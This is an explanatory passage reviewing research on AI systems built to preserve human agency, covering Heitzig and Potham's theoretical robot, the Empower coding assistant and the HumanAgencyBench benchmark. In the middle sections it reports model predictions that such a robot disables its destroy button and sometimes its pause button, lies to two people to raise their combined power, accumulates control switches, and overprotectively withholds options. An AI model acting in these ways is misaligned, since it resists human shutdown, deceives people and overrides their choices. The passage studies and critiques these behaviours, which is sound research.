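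Mitelut and colleagues propose human rights as a more practical starting point. The system would check its actions against a list of protections instead of estimating someone's future agency. The list might include a right not to be locked in or kept out of one's own rooms. If $V(a)$ is the number of listed rights that action $a$ would violate, the rule is to maximise $U$ subject to $V(a) = 0$. DELIVER breaks this rule, so the assistant repairs the doors without calculating any bits. Rights also fit voluntary loss well because their holders can usually waive them, as when a patient with a right to treatment refuses it.

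Lists of rights have weaknesses too. Rights can conflict, and applying them requires the kind of interpretation that Salge and Polani wanted to avoid by using empowerment. A list also works best against identifiable acts. If someone relied on an assistant's good directions and gradually forgot how to find her own way, no single act would violate a right, but a measure of her capabilities over time could detect the loss.

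A list of rights doesn't avoid the question of what agency is either, because whoever writes it decides which options deserve protection, as Nussbaum did with her ten capabilities. But people have argued about rights in public for centuries, and anyone can read a list of them and object to it, which is much harder to do with a value of $\zeta$. A list could set limits that the system must not cross, and a measure of agency could help the system choose among the remaining actions and warn of losses that no right covers.

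## What would an AI system built to preserve or increase human agency do?

The robot in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper pursues only people's long-term power, so how it handles orders, mistakes and off switches must follow from that aim. They prove that four such behaviours do follow, each in a small model where the robot knows how the world works and how a person would act on any goal she might have. They offer several others as hypotheses. Experiments with working assistants have so far tested much simpler versions of the idea.

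### How many options, and how many confirmations?

Suppose the robot can give someone any number $k$ of options, each of which achieves a different one of her possible goals. She is $e^\beta$ times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, so her capability for each goal is

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Her individual power is $\log_2(k\,C^{\zeta})$. Extra options raise $k$ but lower $C$. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $1/k = \zeta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, so the best number is

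$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 19 options, and she gets what she wants only 53% of the time. With five options she would succeed 83% of the time, but her power would be 1.80 bits instead of 2.40. A more careful person would get a longer menu but no better success rate, because the best menu with $\zeta = 2$ always gives a success rate slightly above half. Few people would keep a coffee machine that served the wrong drink almost half the time. A larger $\zeta$ would help, since with $\zeta = 3$ she would get nine or ten options and succeed about 70% of the time, but the axioms do not determine $\zeta$.

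In the model, every extra option also adds a chance of error. But a library with a good catalogue can hold a million books without making anyone more likely to borrow the wrong one, so the formula fits an unlabelled panel of buttons better than a well-organised set of options.

Asking for confirmation is another way to deal with mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and each time she states her choice she gets it wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The robot acts once she has stated the same choice $k$ times in a row, and starts again if she contradicts herself. Each statement takes one step, and each step of delay multiplies her capability by $\gamma_h$. Her capability is then

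$$C_k = \frac{\gamma_h^k\,(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k\right)}.$$

If she makes mistakes 10% of the time and the robot asks for one confirmation, there is an 81% chance that she gives the right order and confirms it, a 1% chance that she gets both wrong, and an 18% chance that they start again. The table shows her capability for several error rates, with $\gamma_h = 0.99$.

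| Error rate | Robot obeys at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 49% | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.472 |

The robot obeys a careful person at once but asks a careless one to confirm her orders. It also obeys at once when a person's orders are almost random, because her confirmations would be no more reliable than the orders. The exact number of confirmations it asks for means little, because it depends on how the model applies discounting. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version did not discount the first round of statements, and the robot asked for two confirmations instead of one at the same error rate.

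The proof assumes that the robot cares only about her current power. If it also cared about her later power, it would have a reason to keep asking, because carrying out the order ends her choice between A and B. Heitzig and Potham point out that the robot must obey eventually, since otherwise she could attain neither goal. But a patient robot could still stall for longer than she would like.

### Promises and off switches

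People plan better when they know what a machine will do, so the robot has a reason to commit in advance to how it will respond to them. Suppose it can perform task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A when she presses the first and B when she presses the second, she can reliably get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it does A without asking, she has 0 bits. If it assigns a task to each button but doesn't tell her which is which, she has to guess. Her capability for each task is then 0.5 and, with $\zeta = 2$, her power is −1 bit.

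Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for one perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit at the start to any fixed plan. The robot does at least as well, and usually better, if it commits to the plan it would have followed anyway. This result depends on the robot's promises being binding. Less comfortably, a robot in the example that had no way to label the buttons would do A unasked rather than let her guess.

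The last of the four proofs concerns a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Working buttons add to a person's power because pausing or destroying the robot might be one of her goals. But the robot's help also adds to her power, and she loses that help if she presses either button. Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button, and that it leaves the pause button working unless she is too likely to press a button or depends too heavily on its help.

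Their proof states her power in bits, but the formula it uses needs the effective number of goals, which is 2 raised to the number of bits. Correcting this doesn't change the general conclusion, but it makes the role of dependence much clearer. The table assumes that each working button adds 1 bit, the robot's discount factor is 0.99 and $\xi\eta = 1$. The last column also assumes that she never presses pause.

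| What the robot's help adds to her power | It leaves the pause button working if her chance of pausing it at each step is below | It leaves the destroy button working too if her chance of pressing it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value | 0.17% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 0.034% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.00025% |

The more useful a robot is, the less often it will accept being switched off. If its help doubles the number of goals a person can attain, it always accepts a pause button. If its help multiplies that number by a thousand, it disables the button when it expects the person to press it more than about once in a thousand steps.

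In this model, the human presses the buttons at random, and the robot's help is always worth having. In reality, people mostly use an off switch when they think something has gone wrong. A robot that wrongly believed it was helping would make the same calculation and disable the same button. The result therefore shows what a correctly designed robot would do, but the main reason to have an off switch is that the design may be faulty. Heitzig and Potham suggest elsewhere adding a small probability that the robot becomes corrupted. This should make the destroy button more valuable, but they do not repeat the proof with that change.

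Each of the four proofs also assumes a different model of human behaviour. In the first, the person picks from a menu with a particular kind of randomness. In the second, they err at a fixed rate, in the third they are perfectly rational, and in the last they press buttons by chance. A real robot would need a single model that covered all of this behaviour, and nobody has proved that all four results would hold under such a model.

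### Less welcome predictions

Heitzig and Potham also expect behaviour that most designers would not want. They present it as a hypothesis in 2026, but worked examples in the supplement to their 2025 paper show that it is possible, though not how common it would be.

One example involves lying to people about each other. Two people each decide whether to give way or press ahead, and the table shows one person's chance of reaching her goal.

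| | The other gives way | The other presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| She gives way | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She presses ahead | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does best to press ahead if they expect the other to give way, and to give way if they expect the other to press ahead. If both have accurate expectations, one presses ahead and is certain to succeed, while the other has a 1/3 chance. The robot can do better by falsely convincing each that the other will press ahead. Both then give way, and each has a 3/4 chance of success. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, the lie raises their combined power $P$ from −3.32 to −1.83. Honest advice could not produce this result, because each would press ahead if they knew the other was about to give way.

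Heitzig and Potham suggest that the lie might be justified, since the two people, taken together, do better. They also propose to remedy it by penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. This penalty would discourage deception without forbidding it, so the robot would still lie if the gain in power were large enough.

In another example, the robot gains power faster than the person it serves. It opens a series of boxes containing switches, each controlling a different part of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot gives her those and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay opening the next box. If every box held ten switches and she could read four of the labels, then after ten boxes she would control 40 parts of the world and the robot 60.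 Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem, because her power grows too. It plainly is a problem on Pettit's view of freedom, because she now depends on how the robot chooses to use its 60 switches.

The robot can also be very protective. Suppose it could give someone a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. Having the pill adds one possible goal to her effective 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gives her the pill only if her chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million. It would weigh the risk of giving her a car or a kitchen knife in the same way, but would give her these more readily because they help with many goals. As with the patient who refused treatment, the robot counts the loss the same even if she chooses it.

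The robot is usually averse to inequality and splits resources equally between two people. But it may give everything to one person if power rises steeply enough with resources, for instance in proportion to their square.

Some of the other hypotheses are reassuring. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people plan on the assumption that others will follow them. They also think the robot would teach useful skills and share information, but call this an intuition.

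### From grid worlds to working assistants

The first experiments used empowerment rather than goals. Du and colleagues' AvE (2020) estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how much the resulting states varied. Franzmeyer and colleagues' altruistic agent followed in 2021. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate a related quantity, effective empowerment, which scales better to large environments. These methods mattered mainly because they made the calculation practical. Du's and Myers's groups mostly tested theirs in simple grids and video game-like worlds.

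Heitzig and Potham tested their own measure in 2025, also on a small grid. A person wants to reach a particular square, but a locked door she cannot open blocks her way. A robot can fetch a key. It does not know which square she wants, and treats every open square as a possible goal.

The robot first learned how a person would walk towards each possible square, and then learned by trial and error which of its own actions increased her power. Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta$ to 2 and $\xi$ to 1, and used a soft policy that allowed occasional poor choices. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps.

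This shows that the objective can produce useful help without any knowledge of what the person wants. It is little evidence that individual power is the right measure, because an assistant that maximised her empowerment would presumably have opened the door too. Heitzig and Potham did not compare their assistant with that one or any other. The grid had no useless switches, no off button and nobody to deceive, so the experiment did not test the proofs or the unwelcome predictions. It also had no second person, so it did not test whether the assistant would reduce a bystander's options, as happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

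### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next lines of code. A long suggestion may start well and then rely on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used empowerment to decide where such an assistant should stop writing.

Their method, called Empower, starts with a finished program and picks a random point in it. A language model then estimates how likely the text after that point is, one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold:

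$$i^* = \max\left\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\right\}.$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code so far, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens, $\hat{\pi}$ is the language model's estimate, and $\eta$ sets the threshold (it is unrelated to the $\eta$ in Heitzig and Potham's formulas). With $\eta = 0.32$, the combined probability of the suggested tokens must stay above about 80%. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.50 after five, so the assistant learns to write the four obvious tokens and leave the next decision to the programmer.

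The link to empowerment takes several steps. Ellis and colleagues define effective empowerment as the mutual information between the next token the person writes and the later text. This can't be larger than the uncertainty about that token:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\leq\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The left side is the information that her next token $\ell^H_{n+1}$ carries about the future text $\ell^+$, and the right side is the entropy of that token. If a language model can easily predict what she will write, writing it gives her little influence, so the assistant may as well write it for her. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single sample, the text that came next, and assume the language model's predictions are close to the person's behaviour.

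The inequality implies that predictable text must have low empowerment, but unpredictable text may have low empowerment too. Whether a programmer calls a variable "count" or "total" is hard to predict and makes no difference to what the program does. The assistant may therefore leave trivial decisions to the programmer along with important ones, much as the toggle board gave a person control over useless switches. It can also take over an important decision if most programmers would make it the same way. A programmer with an unusual plan would then have to notice that the usual choice was wrong for her.

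Effective empowerment also describes what a person tends to do, whereas the original measure describes what she could do. Ellis and colleagues count only her next action, so the calculation leaves out slow effects such as losing the skill of writing routine code. The finished assistant imitates continuations that the rule selected before training and does not maximise anything while it works.

#### Simulated programmers

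Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with language models playing the programmer. To create training data, they had a model write one attempted solution to each of 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The simulated programmer and the assistant then worked on 554 new contest problems, taking turns for up to 50 rounds. In each round, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and added up to ten tokens.

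The comparison assistants included untrained models, some with a length limit, and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
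| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every pairing, but the difference between 21.8% and 19.8% could be due to chance, since standard errors were up to about 2 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. That figure matches one pairing, where the success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.2%. Averaged over the three assistants, the improvement over the same baseline was about 98% with one simulated programmer and 117% with the other.

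Acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness. Llama-3.3-70B, acting as the programmer, accepted more of the suggestions from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens than from Empower, but solved fewer problems with them. Ellis and colleagues so also used a score that rewards correct programs and subtracts for the text the programmer had to read and write. Empower scored highest on that measure too.

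The comparisons do not include a programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was better but not how much any of them helped. They also measure success at one fixed task, so an assistant could score well while making every other program harder to write.

#### Eighteen people

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, a game about crossing a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

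| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

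The preference for Empower was statistically significant ($p = 0.015$). That figure matches a one-sided test of 14 people against 4, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$).

People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they accepted, but the suggestions were only about half as long, so there was less to delete. Participants may simply have liked an assistant that interrupted less often and wrote less at a time. To show that empowerment made the difference, the study would have had to compare Empower with an equally brief assistant.

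The assistant in the user study also used a much lower probability threshold than the one in the simulations, about 6% instead of about 80%, because Ellis and colleagues raised $\eta$ from 0.32 to 4 after a pilot study. At the lower threshold, the assistant often continues past points where the programmer had several reasonable options.

Preferences and acceptance rates show that people liked the assistant, but people can like an assistant even as they lose agency. A direct test would measure whether programmers with the assistant wrote a wider range of programs, departed from the obvious design when they had reason to, or could still write the routine parts alone some months later. The study is encouraging evidence that this is a pleasant way to divide up the work, but weak evidence that the programmers had more control.

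### Scoring chatbots on agency

Another approach is to list behaviours that support agency and check whether existing chatbots show them. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours, wrote tests for each with the help of language models, and kept 500 tests per behaviour. They tested 25 models, using OpenAI's o3 model to score each response by starting at 10 points and deducting points for specific faults.

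| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | makes a choice based on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | includes one false claim in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
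| Encourage learning | asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling, "without directly explaining it". A model that explains it anyway loses at least 7 points. In the test about life decisions, the typical model showed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

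Scores varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, scoring 59.5% on deferring important decisions compared with 17.8% for xAI's, but they did worst at respecting unusual values. xAI's models did relatively well on behaviours that mostly involve following the user's lead and worst on the two that most require resisting it. These differences reflect a disagreement about what agency means. Someone who thinks agency means acting on one's own wishes will value a compliant assistant, while someone more worried about dependence will value one that sometimes declines. Averaging the six scores would hide this disagreement.

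Newer models did not always do better. Several of the latest models in the study scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But on social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94% and its Claude 4 models only 12% to 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary progress in capabilities and safety training does not reliably increase support for agency. The study covers models from 2025 and earlier, so it does not show how current systems behave.

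The scoring is fairly consistent. Four language models used as judges ranked the chatbots in almost the same order. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The low agreement among people suggests that the standard behind the scores is disputed, even if the scores are consistent.

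Some of the six behaviours conflict with other views of agency. An adult may want an AI companion, or may decide after some thought that she would like the model to choose between two jobs for her. Either is her own choice, but the model scores higher on the benchmark if it turns her down. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score may be appropriate for a product designed as a companion.

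The test of clarifying questions also rewards asking without penalizing delay. Every query in it lacks essential information, so an AI system that always asked a question would do well. In Heitzig and Potham's model, by contrast, the right number of questions depends on how often the person makes mistakes and how much she loses by waiting, and asking too many reduces her power. A fuller test would include clear requests and deduct points for unnecessary questions.

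More fundamentally, the benchmark scores single replies to simulated users and does not measure what happens to people afterwards. A student who gets a hint plausibly learns more than one who gets the answer, but the benchmark does not test this. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials, for example in education, and longer conversations. They also advise against training models to maximise the scores. A model could learn to ask a question and recommend caution in every reply without increasing the user's agency.

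Sharma and colleagues, who studied disempowerment in real conversations, want assistants to prioritise human empowerment. They suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users about how they are using the assistant, and that researchers develop benchmarks for empowering behaviour as well as for harm. These recommendations do not commit AI developers to anything. For outsiders to be able to check a developer's commitment, it would have to specify which kind of agency the developer means to protect, since a model can respect a user's odd preferences and still encourage her to depend on it.
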